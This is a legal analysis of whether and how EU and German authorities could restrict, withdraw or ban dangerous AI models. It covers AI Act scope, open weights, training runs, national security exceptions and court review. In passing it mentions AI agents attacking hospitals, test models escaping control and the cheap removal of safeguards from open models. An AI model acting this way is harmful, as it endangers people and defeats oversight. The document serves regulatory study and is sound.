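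The clearest solution would be to amend the AI Act. Pistillo points to California's Senate Bill 53, which expressly requires large developers to assess catastrophic risks from the "internal use" of their frontier models. The EU's legislature could add a similar rule, and another for tests that get out of control. It amended the Act in July 2026 through the Digital Omnibus but left the testing exemption unchanged. A new rule would cover only future incidents.

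Even if the Commission won the argument about scope, it could not withdraw a model from a market where nobody offers it. It would have to request safeguards for the testing itself, which it can do only after an evaluation of the model. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, suggested to Soares that regulators could restrict a model's internet access until the developer has solved the safety problems. He also warned that a provider can say it has shut down one model and moved to another, so an order that names a single version may soon have no effect.

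### Providers outside the EU

The AI Act applies to anyone who places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based (Article 2(1)). An American firm that sells access in Munich therefore has largely the same duties as a French one.

Article 54 is meant to make those duties enforceable by requiring the provider to have an authorised representative in the EU. The representative keeps the technical documentation, answers the AI Office's questions and must give up the mandate if the provider breaks the rules. This gives officials a contact in the EU, but the representative may be a small law office and cannot switch the model off.

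The guidelines also cover indirect sales. Suppose a Californian developer licenses its model to a Canadian software company, which builds an assistant and sells it in Germany. The developer then counts as the model's provider in the EU, unless it has excluded distribution and use there "in a clear and unequivocal way". If the developer has excluded them, the Canadian company becomes the model's provider and takes on duties that it can hardly fulfil without the developer's help.

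Meta's 2025 licence for Llama 4 withheld the models from people and companies based in the EU but still let Europeans use products built on them. This would probably not count as excluding the EU in the Commission's sense.

A withdrawal ends supply to European customers. This works well if the danger is to the users themselves, for example when a chatbot encourages self-harm. It does much less against a model that is good at breaking into computers. A criminal in Brazil can still use the model against a German hospital, while the hospital's own security team loses access to it. The order would also not necessarily remove the model from European data centres. If the developer rents servers in Frankfurt to serve customers in Brazil, it is not supplying the EU market, and the AI Act might allow this.

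The Commission also has less leverage after a withdrawal, so the threat of withdrawal may achieve more than withdrawal itself. A company that hopes to return to Europe will probably keep answering questions, but one that has given up on Europe has little reason to report its next incident. US courts do not normally collect fines for foreign authorities.

### Once the weights are public

A developer cannot treat publishing a model's weights as part of its testing. The guidelines treat the first upload to a public repository for download in the EU as placing the model on the market. The provider is the uploader, not the platform that hosts the file. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) warns that researchers who publish models alongside their papers on GitHub or Hugging Face may also face liability under the Act.

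Providers that release a model under an open licence are exempt from some paperwork and don't need to appoint a representative in the EU, unless the model has systemic risk. A Chinese developer of a model with systemic risk must therefore appoint a representative even if it releases the weights for free.

Once copies of a model circulate, other people can modify them. Under the guidelines, somebody who modifies a model counts as a new provider only if the change significantly affects its generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The rough test is whether the modification used more than a third of the computation that went into the original. Removing a model's safeguards takes a tiny fraction of that. The one-third mark is only indicative, so the Commission could still argue that the systemic risk has changed significantly, but it would first have to find out who made the change.

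The six measures that a government might want fare very differently after publication:

| Measure | Who can still carry it out | What it achieves |
|---|---|---|
| Demand information | The developer | Test results help others to protect themselves |
| Order safeguards | Companies that offer the model as a service | Protects those services; people with their own copy can remove the safeguards |
| Stop sale or access | The developer, hosting platforms and sellers of products built on the model | Slows the spread but leaves existing copies |
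| Stop use by a particular operator | Any known user, such as a hospital | Works much as before |
| Cut network access or seize hardware | Data centres and network operators | Stops the copies that officials can find |
| Stop training or testing | Whoever is modifying a copy | Comes too late for the original training |

The Commission cannot address a request under the AI Act to a hosting platform. An authority could instead report a model's download page to the platform as illegal content, as the Berlin data protection commissioner did with DeepSeek's apps.

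Once a model's weights are published, the measures that still work are mostly national ones aimed at a known user or machine. They suit a few serious cases but not thousands of private copies. The Commission's best opportunity to act is before publication. If a developer has notified the Commission of a large training run, the AI Office may have weeks or months to ask whether the developer intends to publish the weights and how it has assessed the risk.

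### Could anyone stop a training run?

No provision in EU or German law expressly allows an authority to halt the training of an AI model because the finished model might be dangerous. Developers do not need a licence to train a model. Under the AI Act, the Commission may learn of a large training run before it begins, but its guidelines refer to "close informal cooperation" during training, not to permission.

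The Commission could try to derive such a power from the existing text by arguing that the model's life cycle has begun, that Article 55 covers risks from development, and that a pause is a safeguard it may request under Article 93. A developer would cite the exemption in Articles 2(8) and 3(63), and for a new model it would probably win. The Commission would also need an evaluation that raised serious concern about an unfinished model. It would have a stronger case over further training of a model already on the market, because the exemption no longer applies. In September, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen announced that she would bring leading AI developers together to discuss how to "pace" the technology, according to Soares. Such talks could slow training only if the companies agree.

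German police law applies whether or not a model is on the market. But training itself harms nobody, and fear of what the finished model may be able to do is not a concrete danger. The police could stop a training run in Frankfurt only if the model had started to attack other computers from the training servers, or if there were specific signs that it was about to. Once in force, the BKA's new power to prohibit the operation of an IT system will also depend on a danger of attacks.

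Under foreign trade law, the Economics Ministry could arguably prohibit a data centre in Germany from renting its computers to a foreign developer for up to six months if the training run endangered Germany's essential security interests. The law could apply because the data centre is selling a service abroad. Nobody has used the power in this way, and it would not cover a German company training a model on its own machines. Permits are even less suitable. A large data centre needs one for its diesel generators, but officials may use it to control exhaust fumes and noise, not the abilities of a model.

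Whether the AI Act applies depends on where the developer will offer the model, not where the model is trained. A training run in Virginia can trigger the duty to notify the Commission if the model is meant for European customers, while a run in Frankfurt may not if the model will be sold only in Asia. German police powers depend on where the machines are, so the police could act only against the run in Frankfurt. Even there, they might only interrupt the work, because developers regularly save copies of a model during training, and a company with such a copy in the United States could continue there from the last saved point.

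## Can Germany ban a model on its own?

On 11 September 2026, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told a journalist who had asked about the incidents involving OpenAI's agents that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall a model "in extreme cases" (Cornelißen 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). By early December it had done none of these things. If the federal government were convinced that a model threatened Germany's power supply, but the Commission thought better safeguards would be enough, could Germany ban the model by itself?

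Two principles of EU law conflict here. In the internal market, a product that meets the common rules may be sold in every member state, even if one government wants stricter rules. But Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union (TEU) makes each member state solely responsible for its own national security. No court has yet had to apply both principles to a ban on an AI model.

### Why the AI Act stands in the way

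According to the AI Act's first recital, member states may not restrict the development, marketing or use of AI systems unless the Act explicitly authorises it. Some governments had begun to consider their own rules, and the legislature feared that differences between them would fragment the market (Mishcon de Reya, *Recital 3*).

Once the EU has regulated a matter completely, member states can no longer add their own rules, even stricter ones. Lawyers call this pre-emption. *Legal Imaginations of the AI Act*, a 2026 article in the Common Market Law Review, argues that pre-emption is probably the Act's main effect. The Act covers almost all AI systems but imposes substantive duties on only a fraction of them. On this view, if the Act sets few duties for a chatbot, national parliaments cannot add more, because the EU legislature wanted such products to circulate freely.

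A German ministry would probably fail if it argued from the first recital, which mentions only systems, that member states can still regulate models. Article 1 says the Act includes harmonised rules for placing general-purpose models on the market, and Article 88 gives the Commission "exclusive powers" to supervise and enforce those rules. Under the text in activeMind.legal's *Article 88*, national market surveillance authorities can only ask the Commission for help, and there is no deadline for its reply.

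The German government followed this division when it drafted the KI-MIG. The Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Durchführung der Verordnung (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), the bill it sent to parliament in March, applies to AI systems under section 1, so the Bundesnetzagentur could not have used that version to ban a model.

However, Article 88 does not rule out every national measure that affects a model, because the Commission's exclusive power covers only enforcement of the AI Act's chapter on general-purpose models. A German authority that banned a model because its developer had assessed the risks badly would be enforcing that chapter. A police officer who disconnects an agent while it is attacking a hospital would not be, because the officer does not have to examine the developer's risk assessment. A ban on a model merely because it is too capable lies between these cases, but closer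 to the first. The Commission can already have a model withdrawn for that reason, so the German government would be replacing the Commission's judgement with its own.

Article 88 also contains a reservation for the "division of competences between Member States and the Union based on the Treaties". A government could cite it to argue that the Commission's exclusive power ends where national security begins. But the reservation appears in the sentence that entrusts the work to the AI Office, so it may mean only that assigning the work within the Commission does not alter anyone's powers. An EU regulation could not override the treaties in any case, so the government would do better to rely on Article 4(2) TEU itself.

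Germany would gain little by arguing that the Commission had failed to act. In the 1990s Britain refused licences to export live sheep to Spain because it believed that Spanish slaughterhouses were breaking EU animal welfare rules. In 1996 the Court of Justice held that a member state may not take protective measures on its own authority because another state has broken EU law. The Court would probably take a similar view if the Commission were at fault. Germany could sue the Commission for failing to act, but would struggle to win because the Commission has wide discretion over whether to request a withdrawal.

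### The country-of-origin rule and Google Ireland

The E-Commerce Directive of 2000 would be a second obstacle to banning an online service. It makes the member state where an online provider is established responsible for supervising it, and generally bars other member states from restricting its services. OpenAI provides ChatGPT to users in Germany through an Irish subsidiary, so Ireland would supervise the service and Germany generally could not restrict it.

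The Court of Justice enforced this principle strictly in 2023. A 2021 Austrian law required communication platforms to set up procedures for reporting illegal content, with fines of up to €10 million. Google Ireland, Meta Platforms Ireland and TikTok, all established in Ireland, challenged it. The Court held that Austria could not impose general and abstract duties on a whole category of providers from other member states, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Combating illegal content on the Internet* (2023). Otherwise, Austria would encroach on Ireland's powers, and each platform would have to follow different laws at once. The Court later confirmed the principle, as *CJEU stands by country-of-origin principle for online service providers* reports.

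The directive allows exceptions for specific services that seriously endanger public security, which expressly includes national security. Germany would first have to ask Ireland to act and notify the Commission of its plan. In urgent cases it could act first and notify both as soon as possible, with reasons. The Commission would then examine the measure and could ask Germany to lift it.

A ban on one named model might not count as a measure against a specific service. A developer may sell the same model through its own chatbot, several cloud companies and hundreds of other firms' assistants. If the ban forbids all of them to offer the model, it applies to an open category of providers, much like the Austrian law. According to the ICLR case report on the judgment, the directive does not allow measures that are aimed at a category described in general terms and apply to any provider in it.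 The government would argue that the ban is specific because it concerns a single product. An order to OpenAI's Irish subsidiary to block ChatGPT in Germany would be easier to defend as a measure against a specific service.

A provider established only outside the EU cannot rely on the country-of-origin rule or on the freedom to provide services within the EU. DeepSeek, which told the Italian authorities that it did not operate in Italy, would therefore have a weaker case than OpenAI. But the AI Act also applies to Chinese and American developers that sell in Europe, so it would probably pre-empt a national ban on their models too. The GDPR itself gave the Italian authority the power to issue its orders against ChatGPT and DeepSeek, so those orders do not show that a member state can ban a model under national law alone.

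### What the treaties leave to the member states

The strongest argument for a national ban is that the Commission and a national government have different responsibilities. Pralle and colleagues note that the Act defines systemic risk without reference to how exposed any single country is. If a model were dangerous mainly because of a weakness in German control systems, the Commission might find no systemic risk at EU level, leaving the federal government with a danger that nobody else was required to assess.

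Article 2(3) of the AI Act supports this view up to a point. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2*, the Act does not affect the member states' competences concerning national security. The same provision exempts AI systems that companies or authorities sell or use exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. This exemption allows Germany's foreign intelligence service to use a system that does not comply with the Act, but it does not help the government ban a commercial chatbot, which has many other purposes. A ban would have to rely on the general statement about competences, which does not specify what a state may do.

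Article 114 TFEU, the main legal basis of the AI Act, also contains several safeguards for states that want more protection than the common rules provide:

- Under paragraph 4, a state may keep an older national rule that serves major needs such as public security. Germany had no rule on general-purpose models to keep.
- Under paragraph 5, a state may introduce a new rule if new scientific evidence shows a problem specific to that state. The rule must protect the environment or the working environment, so it could hardly cover cyberattacks on power grids.
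- Paragraph 10 allows EU laws to include safeguard clauses under which a state can take provisional measures. Article 79 of the AI Act provides such a procedure for systems, but the Act has no equivalent for models.

National rules under paragraphs 4 and 5 need approval from the Commission, which normally has six months to decide and can be strict. When Germany wanted to keep its own limits for heavy metals in toys, the Commission refused for arsenic, antimony and mercury, and the Court of Justice upheld the refusal in 2015. The lack of a safeguard clause for models weakens the case for a national ban even more. The same regulation has one for systems, so the legislature probably left models to the Commission on purpose.

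The treaty's security exceptions are also narrower than they sound. Article 346 TFEU allows a state to protect its essential security interests in the production of, and trade in, arms, munitions and war material. A model built to guide military drones might qualify, but a general assistant would not become war material just because it can find security holes. A more useful part of Article 346 could be the right to withhold information if disclosing it would harm a state's essential security interests. Germany might be able to keep an intelligence report from the Commission, but it could not use this right to withhold all its reasons for a ban.

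Article 347 covers war, serious international tension that threatens war, and serious internal disturbances that affect law and order, situations the Court of Justice has described as wholly exceptional. It requires member states to consult each other so that one state's emergency measures do not disrupt the internal market. The January blackout might qualify if looting spread and the police lost control of several cities, but a worrying test report would not.

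Greece relied on this article in 1994 when it imposed a trade embargo on what is now North Macedonia. The Commission sued, but the Court did not grant it an interim order, and the dispute ended without a judgment after Greece lifted the embargo. The Court's Advocate General had advised the Court to leave the Greek government considerable discretion in judging the threat of war. Germany could cite that opinion in a real crisis, although it would not be binding.

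### Why invoking national security is not enough

The case of La Quadrature du Net, a French digital rights group, concerned a French requirement that telecoms companies keep data on all their customers' communications, partly to protect national security. The French government and others argued that EU privacy rules did not apply to such measures, because Article 4(2) TEU reserves national security to the member states.

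The Court of Justice of the European Union rejected this argument on 6 October 2020. It accepted that member states define their essential security interests, but held that a security purpose alone "cannot render EU law inapplicable". The Court distinguished between what a state does itself and what it requires private companies to do. National law and human rights treaties apply when an intelligence service collects data with its own equipment, but a state must comply with EU law when it orders telecoms companies to keep the data and the EU regulates that field.

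The judgment still allowed a state to require companies to retain data generally when it faces a serious threat to national security that is genuine and present or foreseeable, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgments in Case C-623/17, Privacy International* (2020). The order must be limited to what is strictly necessary, apply for a limited time and be subject to review by a court or an independent authority. Germany could design a temporary ban around these conditions. But the Court might not accept even a carefully limited ban, because the EU privacy directive in that case expressly allowed national restrictions for security reasons, while the AI Act's chapter on models contains no such permission.

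The Court also defined national security narrowly. In Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* (2024), Plixavra Vogiatzoglou explains that the term covers activities that could seriously destabilise a country's fundamental structures, such as terrorism. A general and permanent risk of disturbances or serious crime falls under public security, where EU law applies in full. She adds that the two categories are hard to separate in practice.

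By this definition, evidence that a hostile state was about to use a particular model against the German power grid would probably concern national security. The possibility that a customer may one day misuse a very capable model resembles a permanent risk, so it would fall under public security. Most arguments for banning a model before it has caused harm are based on this second kind of risk.

Vogiatzoglou also argues that Article 2(3) of the AI Act, which exempts AI for national security even when private companies are involved, may contradict the judgment. If the Court agreed, it would narrow the exemption, since an ordinary regulation cannot override the treaties as the Court interprets them.

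National courts have not always accepted the Court of Justice's view. *National Security Concerns as an Exception to EU Standards on Data Protection* describes how France's highest administrative court, the Conseil d'État, reviewed the standards in La Quadrature du Net in 2021 against the needs of national security and the fight against terrorism. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court has refused to follow the Court of Justice once, in a 2020 ruling on the European Central Bank's bond purchases, but a government could hardly plan a ban on the assumption that it would do so again.

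### A general ban on a named model

A Bundestag law forbidding anyone in Germany to offer or use the model would be the measure most open to legal challenge of those a German government might consider. It would restrict marketing and use, replace the Commission's decision with a German one and apply to providers from other member states. Because it would impose duties on private companies, the government could not avoid EU law by citing national security.

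Directive 2015/1535 also requires member states to notify the Commission of draft technical rules, including bans on online services, and normally to wait three months before adopting them, with an exception for urgent and unforeseeable dangers. If Germany failed to notify the Commission, courts could not apply the law against companies. Even if Germany did notify the Commission, a German court that found the law incompatible with EU law would have to disregard it without waiting for parliament to repeal it.

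The government could improve its chances with a narrower rule that covered only operators of power grids, hospitals and other critical facilities. The EU's main cyber-security directive, NIS2, sets minimum standards and allows member states to require a higher level of protection. A rule about what software may run in a control room would fit that purpose better than a ban for the whole population. The AI Act could still block such a rule, since it also limits national restrictions on the use of AI systems. But the government could rely on a specific EU provision and point out that ordinary users were unaffected.

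National law may also have more room where the AI Act does not apply. If an unreleased model falls under the testing exemption, the Act probably could not prevent Germany from regulating its testing. The first recital mentions restrictions on "development", but a recital cannot extend the Act to activities that Article 2(8) excludes. The Commission therefore has two reasons to argue that the Act covers escaped test models. It could investigate the developers itself, and it could keep 27 governments from writing their own rules. A developer that successfully argues in Brussels that its model is exempt might later face a German law on dangerous AI tests.

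No federal ministry appears to have claimed a power to ban a general-purpose model nationally. In its March bill, the federal government said implementing the AI Act was mandatory and listed a single market for AI among the Act's aims. In June, the National Security Council decided to found the AI safety institute, with plans to analyse models and develop common standards with foreign partners, according to The Decoder's *Germany's National Security Council greenights an AI Safety Institute*. The AfD wants German rules instead of European ones, but it would need a majority in Brussels to repeal the AI Act because the Bundestag cannot do so.

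### A police order against one operator

The Hessian police would have a much stronger legal basis for ordering the start-up in Frankfurt to disconnect an agent that was attacking hospitals. The AI Act regulates how companies develop, sell and use AI, not how authorities avert imminent attacks. The EU legislature also expected other national laws to remain in force. In the recitals to the Digital Omnibus, published in the Official Journal of the European Union, it calls on authorities to prevent overlaps and divergent enforcement between "sectoral and national laws", which would make little sense if the AI Act had displaced all those national laws.

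The country-of-origin rule does not protect the start-up, because Germany is its home state. If an Irish company operated the agent, the police would have to rely on the directive's exception for a specific service that endangers public security. An attack in progress is about as clear a case for that exception as there could be, and the urgent procedure would allow the police to act before notifying Ireland and the Commission.

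The Court of Justice considered such an order in a case about laser games. In 1994 the authorities in Bonn prohibited the company Omega from running games in its "laserdrome" in which players simulated killing each other. Omega had obtained its equipment from a British company, and such games were legal in Britain. The Court accepted the order in 2004 because Germany could treat the protection of human dignity as a matter of public policy even if other countries judged the games differently, and because the order banned only the version in which players shot at people. There were no EU rules on laser games, so the ruling does not resolve the argument about pre-emption. But it confirms that a local order against one operator can be compatible with the internal market.

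The legal risk depends largely on the reasons the police give. They are averting a concrete danger if they write that the agent is breaking into hospital networks and must go offline until it stops. But if they write that the underlying model is too capable for anyone to run safely, they are judging the model, which is the Commission's task. Sending identical orders to every company using the model, including those whose agents had harmed nobody, would raise the same problem, and a court could treat a hundred such orders as a national ban.

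### Keeping the model out of federal agencies

The legally safest measure is to ban the model from the federal government's own computers. Such a ban governs only how the state does its own work, and everyone else in Germany can still buy the model. In La Quadrature du Net, the Court treated a state's own security activities differently from orders to private companies. The AI Act sets conditions for selling and using AI, but it does not give providers a right to have the government as a customer.

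Other governments have banned AI products from official use without waiting for the Commission. In July 2025, after a warning from its cyber-security agency, the Czech government banned DeepSeek's products from the state administration but left private individuals free to use them. In Germany, the BSI already sets minimum security standards for federal IT, and the cabinet could agree on a common rule for all federal ministries. The cabinet could not bind the states, which decide what their own police forces and tax offices use.

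An exclusion can still violate EU law when the government buys AI through public tenders. Austria had a single company print its passports and other official documents without a tender, arguing that the work was too sensitive. In 2018 the Court of Justice found a violation because Austria had not shown that a tender would have endangered its security interests. A German ministry that excluded one model from a tender would therefore need a security reason it could explain and apply equally to comparable products. American bidders can generally rely on an international procurement agreement with the EU, but Chinese bidders cannot. In 2025 the Court confirmed in a case about a Chinese train manufacturer that companies from countries without such an agreement have no right to equal treatment.

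The government would take a greater risk if it extended the exclusion to its contractors. It could reasonably forbid a consultancy to enter a ministry's files into the model, but if it refused to work with any consultancy that used the model for other clients, it would be using public contracts to restrict the private market. Its control over Deutsche Bahn is also limited, because the federal government owns the company but it operates under private law. Ministers cannot instruct its engineers as they can instruct officials, so keeping the model out of railway signalling would require the board's cooperation or an order under the rules for critical facilities.

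## Which measures need a court or a parliament?

Prior approval from a court or parliament is the exception in both German and EU law. Authorities need it mainly to intrude into homes and private computers, and to declare an emergency. The Commission can ask a developer to withdraw a model, the Bundesnetzagentur can ban an AI product and the Hessian police can disconnect a server without such approval.

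Courts usually become involved after an order is issued, when someone affected by it sues, and they can annul the order only if it is unlawful. Parliaments can also end some measures, even lawful ones, if a majority finds them unwise.

### When a challenge suspends a German order

Article 19(4) of the Basic Law guarantees access to the courts to anyone, including a company, whose rights a public authority may have violated. An American developer cannot rely on the constitutional protection of property or occupation, because the Constitutional Court has extended those rights only to companies from Germany and other EU states. But the developer can still challenge an order in the administrative courts, which are open to any legal person.

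The guarantee does more for people the state restricts than for people who want the state to restrict someone else. In February 2026 the Constitutional Court refused to hear a complaint against licences for arms exports to Israel. It said the Basic Law does not require the export rules to protect third parties in general (Bundesverfassungsgericht, *Unzulässige Verfassungsbeschwerde gegen Genehmigungen für die Ausfuhr von Rüstungsgütern nach Israel*, 2026). A Frankfurt resident would probably face a similar obstacle if she sued to make the government restrict an AI model she feared. A hospital under attack would have a better case, because the police can have a duty to act when lives are in danger.

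A company does not normally have to obey an order while it is challenging it. Under section 80 of the Code of Administrative Court Procedure (Niedersächsisches Innenministerium, *VwGO*, 2026), a lawsuit suspends the order, and so does an objection, a complaint to the authority that usually has to come before the lawsuit. If the company loses in the first court, the suspension lasts until three months after the deadline for giving reasons for an appeal. The company could therefore keep selling a banned product for a year or more.

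Under the exceptions in Section 80, a challenge does not suspend urgent orders by police officers, so the start-up in Frankfurt could not keep its agent running by sending the police an objection. A challenge also has no such effect if a statute rules out suspension, as foreign trade law does for the Economics Ministry's orders. In all other cases, the authority has to order immediate enforcement itself. A municipal office acting under the Hessian police statute has to do so too, because its staff are not police officers.

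The KI-MIG removes suspensive effect for only a few AI orders. The exceptions depend on the sector, not on how dangerous the system is. According to the Bundesgesetzblatt, section 11(7) removes suspensive effect for all of BaFin's orders under the act, including threats of penalty payments. It does the same for orders on AI in certain radio equipment and medical devices. The Bundesnetzagentur's orders are not covered, except those on radio equipment, which it supervises itself. If BaFin orders a bank to stop using a loan program, the bank must stop even if it objects. The company in Leipzig whose image generator undresses people in photographs could object and carry on, unless the Bundesnetzagentur had ordered immediate enforcement.

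The Bundesnetzagentur may even have a duty to order immediate enforcement. In 1990 the Court of Justice held that Germany had broken EU law by letting wine producers' objections suspend orders to distil surplus table wine. A ban on a practice that the AI Act prohibits would lose much of its effect if the company could continue the practice throughout the lawsuit.

### The Leipzig company goes to court

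Suppose the Bundesnetzagentur orders the Leipzig company on a Monday to take its generator off the German market by Wednesday evening. It orders immediate enforcement and threatens a penalty payment. The general federal rules allow up to €25,000 each time.

The agency must explain in writing why the company should not benefit from the usual suspension. Repeating that the generator breaks Article 5 of the AI Act is not enough, because that is the reason for the ban itself. According to VG München's *Fehlerhafte Sofortvollzugsanordnung des Jugendamts bei Inobhutnahme* (2020), a ruling on a child taken into care, the authority must show from the facts of the individual case why enforcement cannot wait and why the other side's interest must give way. The Bundesnetzagentur could write, for example, that users are making new images every day and that victims can't get them back once somebody has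 shared them.

If danger is imminent, the authority can leave out these reasons by calling the order an emergency measure (*Notstandsmaßnahme*). Such an order is made under ordinary law, not the emergency provisions of the Basic Law.

On Tuesday the company files its objection with the Bundesnetzagentur, which will decide on it itself because the only authority above it is a ministry. The objection stage does not exist everywhere. In a practice case for law students from Mohr Siebeck (2026), a local authority in North Rhine-Westphalia gives an owner three days to clear a hall and orders immediate enforcement, and under state law the owner must go straight to court. The Bundesnetzagentur is based in the same state, but that rule does not cover federal authorities.

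Because the objection no longer suspends the ban, the company also asks a court to restore the suspension under section 80(5). If a federal authority issued the order, the court at that authority's seat is responsible. For an authority in Bonn, this is the Administrative Court in Cologne. Markard notes in *Antrag nach § 80 V VwGO*, a checklist for students, that lawyers disagree about whether the objection must be filed before the court application. A careful lawyer therefore files both on the same day.

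The judges first read the agency's reasons for immediate enforcement. If these are only stock phrases, many courts lift the immediate enforcement but leave the ban itself in place, and the agency can order enforcement again with better reasons. Otherwise, the judges quickly assess whether the ban is lawful. In a dispute over a permit, VG Koblenz (2023) held that the prospects of the main case matter when its result is clearly foreseeable. If the challenge is obviously well founded, the court must grant the suspension.

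The result may not be obvious here, because the company says it has reasonable safeguards and the agency says its testers got around them with one simple request. There is no time to commission an expert report, so the court relies mostly on logs, test results and sworn statements. If it cannot tell who will win, it compares the consequences of wrongly keeping the ban with those of wrongly lifting it. The company would lose some weeks of revenue in the first case, and more people would find sexual images of themselves on the internet in the second, so the court would probably keep the ban.

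The court can attach conditions or a time limit to the suspension under section 80(5). For example, it could allow the generator back online on condition that the generator rejects photographs of real people. If the company breaks the condition or new facts emerge, the court can change its decision at any time.

The code sets no deadline for the ruling. The presiding judge can decide alone in urgent cases, and courts sometimes issue a provisional order for the few days they need to read the file. The losing side has two weeks to appeal to the Higher Administrative Court in Münster. The main case continues in the meantime, and the company can still win it months after losing the urgent case.

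The police may have finished before any judge sees the case. If they still hold the server, the court can order them to return it. If they have given it back, an owner with a good reason, such as the risk of another seizure, can still ask for a ruling that the seizure was unlawful.

### Review in Luxembourg

A developer that wants to challenge a Commission decision about its model has to go to the General Court in Luxembourg rather than a German court, because only the EU courts may annul an EU act. The company has two months, plus ten days for distance, to bring an action for annulment under Article 263 TFEU. It can argue that the Commission lacked the power to make the decision, made a serious procedural mistake, broke EU law or misused its powers.

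Only the addressee of the decision can easily sue. A German hospital that loses a model it depends on would have to show that the decision affects it directly and individually, and individual effect is very hard to show for one customer among thousands. The federal government, however, can sue without showing any interest of its own.

Under Article 278, unlike under the German rule, the developer has to comply while the case is pending. It can ask the president of the General Court to suspend the decision or, under Article 279, to order other interim measures. The president can do this before the Commission has replied. The developer must show that its case is not unfounded at first sight and that waiting for the judgment would cause it serious and irreparable harm. Its interests must also outweigh those on the other side.

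Lost revenue is usually not irreparable harm, because money can make up for it later. A start-up facing bankruptcy because its only model is off the market has a better argument than Google. Even a company that proves irreparable harm can lose. In September 2023 the President of the General Court suspended Amazon's duty under the DSA to publish an archive of its advertisements. The Vice-President of the Court of Justice reversed this in March 2024. He accepted that Amazon might suffer serious and irreparable harm, but gave more weight to the aims of the DSA. A judge would be unlikely to give less weight to the safety of power grids than to transparent advertising.

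In the main case, the judges decide questions of law for themselves. They give the Commission more discretion on complex technical questions, such as how likely a model is to help attackers. But they check whether the Commission's evidence is accurate, reliable and complete, and whether it supports the conclusion. The Commission could therefore have trouble defending a withdrawal based on press reports.

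The court has broader power over fines. Under Article 101 of the AI Act, it can cancel, reduce or increase a fine the Commission has imposed, so a company that sues over the amount risks having to pay more.

### Can a developer challenge a "request"?

Article 93 of the AI Act uses the word "request", so it is unclear whether a court could annul a measure taken under it. Since a case brought by IBM in 1981, the Court of Justice has asked whether a measure has binding legal effects that clearly change the company's position, regardless of the measure's form or title. In 2018 the Court refused to review a Commission recommendation on online gambling because the recommendation was not binding.

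A developer would argue that a request is more than advice, because a company can be fined for ignoring it. The developer could add that the Commission must name the available remedies, which would make little sense if there were none.

The best argument on the other side comes from competition law, where the Commission can send a company either a simple request for information or a formal decision that requires an answer, and the company can challenge only the decision. The legislature chose the word "request" in Article 93 of the AI Act, so the Commission might argue that the decision a company can challenge comes later, with the fine. But a company can refuse to answer a simple request in competition law without penalty, while refusing an Article 93 request is an infringement. If a developer had to break the rule and wait for a fine before it could go to court, it would hardly have the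 effective remedy that Article 47 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights guarantees.

A court would therefore probably allow a developer to challenge a definite request to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Questions sent during a structured dialogue would not qualify. Even a developer unsure whether a request can be challenged has reason to act within the two-month deadline, because if it can be, a developer that misses the deadline may no longer be able to dispute the request when the fine arrives.

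### Where a judge must agree first

Article 13 of the Basic Law protects the home, and officials need a judge's order to search it except in imminent danger. The Constitutional Court also counts business premises as homes, but gives them less protection. Market surveillance officials may therefore enter a software company's office during business hours under section 11 of the KI-MIG, look around and ask for documents. If they want to open locked doors to find a second server room that the company denies having, that is a search, and they need a judge's order unless the delay would defeat its purpose.

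The exception will matter at night, when a judge may not be on call. In 2019 the Constitutional Court held that a judge must be reachable every day from 6 a.m. to 9 p.m. Outside those hours, a court district needs a judge on call only if night searches are more than rare there. If an AI agent attacks hospitals at 3 a.m., the Frankfurt police may have to enter the data centre without an order and write down why they could not wait.

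The police do not need a judge's order merely to take the server if they are averting a danger, but investigators normally need one to take it as evidence in a criminal case. In a cyberattack, the police often have both aims. Courts look at which aim was the main one, and the police should record this clearly in their files.

The rules are strictest for secret access to someone's computer. In 2008 the Constitutional Court struck down a state law that let an intelligence agency secretly search computers over the internet. The court derived a new basic right, to the confidentiality and integrity of IT systems, from the general right of personality. Authorities may secretly infiltrate a system only if facts point to a concrete danger to an interest of paramount importance, such as life or the foundations of the state. A judge must normally approve the infiltration in advance.

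An AI agent has no such right, but a dentist whose computer it has taken over does. If the BKA wanted to enter her computer without telling her and delete the agent, it would gain access to her patients' files and would normally need a court order under the new cyber-defence law. It would be simpler to phone her and ask her to unplug the computer.

EU law has one comparable case. Under the Digital Services Act (DSA), suspension is the last resort against a very large platform, and an Irish court would have to order any suspension of ChatGPT.

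### What only a statute can do

An authority that restricts people's rights needs a statute that allows it. For example, section 1 of the *Foreign Trade and Payments Act* (2013), in Respectus' English version, makes trade with other countries free except for restrictions in the act or in ordinances based on it. A minister who objected to a foreign AI model could not act against it without such a restriction.

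Parliament also has to decide the essential questions itself. In 1978 the Constitutional Court applied this rule to a nuclear reactor at Kalkar. It held that only the legislature could decide whether Germany should use nuclear energy, because the decision affected the whole population and its consequences were hard to foresee. But the legislature did not have to set every safety standard. It could refer to the current state of science and technology and let the authorities apply that standard as knowledge advanced.

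To create a German licensing system for training frontier models, parliament would probably have to pass a statute saying that developers need a licence, roughly which models are dangerous enough to require one, and what happens to those who train without it. The government could set the test methods by ordinance, since these change every few months. It could not introduce the whole system by ordinance under a vague power to avert risks, because Article 80 of the Basic Law requires the statute to define the content, purpose and extent of any power to issue ordinances.

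### Parliaments that can end a measure

Foreign trade ordinances take effect without a Bundestag vote, but the Bundestag can force their repeal. Under section 12(4) of the Foreign Trade and Payments Act, the government must send the Bundestag each ordinance promptly after publication and repeal it if the Bundestag demands this within four months. The Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Bundestages (2015), parliament's research service, cite a similar power in the Energy Security Act. They also list statutes, for example on waste and fertilisers, that let the Bundestag change or reject an ordinance.

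On 22 July 2024, for example, the government published an ordinance requiring licences for exports of certain new technologies with military uses. The Chancellor sent it to the Bundestag on 30 August, according to the Deutscher Bundestag's *Einundzwanzigste Verordnung zur Änderung der Außenwirtschaftsverordnung* (2024). The economics committee's report, the Deutscher Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Wirtschaftsausschusses* (2024), is dated 11 November, when members had eleven days left to demand repeal. The Bundesrat can only send the Bundestag an opinion, and it chose not to give one on an earlier ordinance, according to its resolution *Zwölfte Verordnung zur Änderung der Außenwirtschaftsverordnung* (2019).

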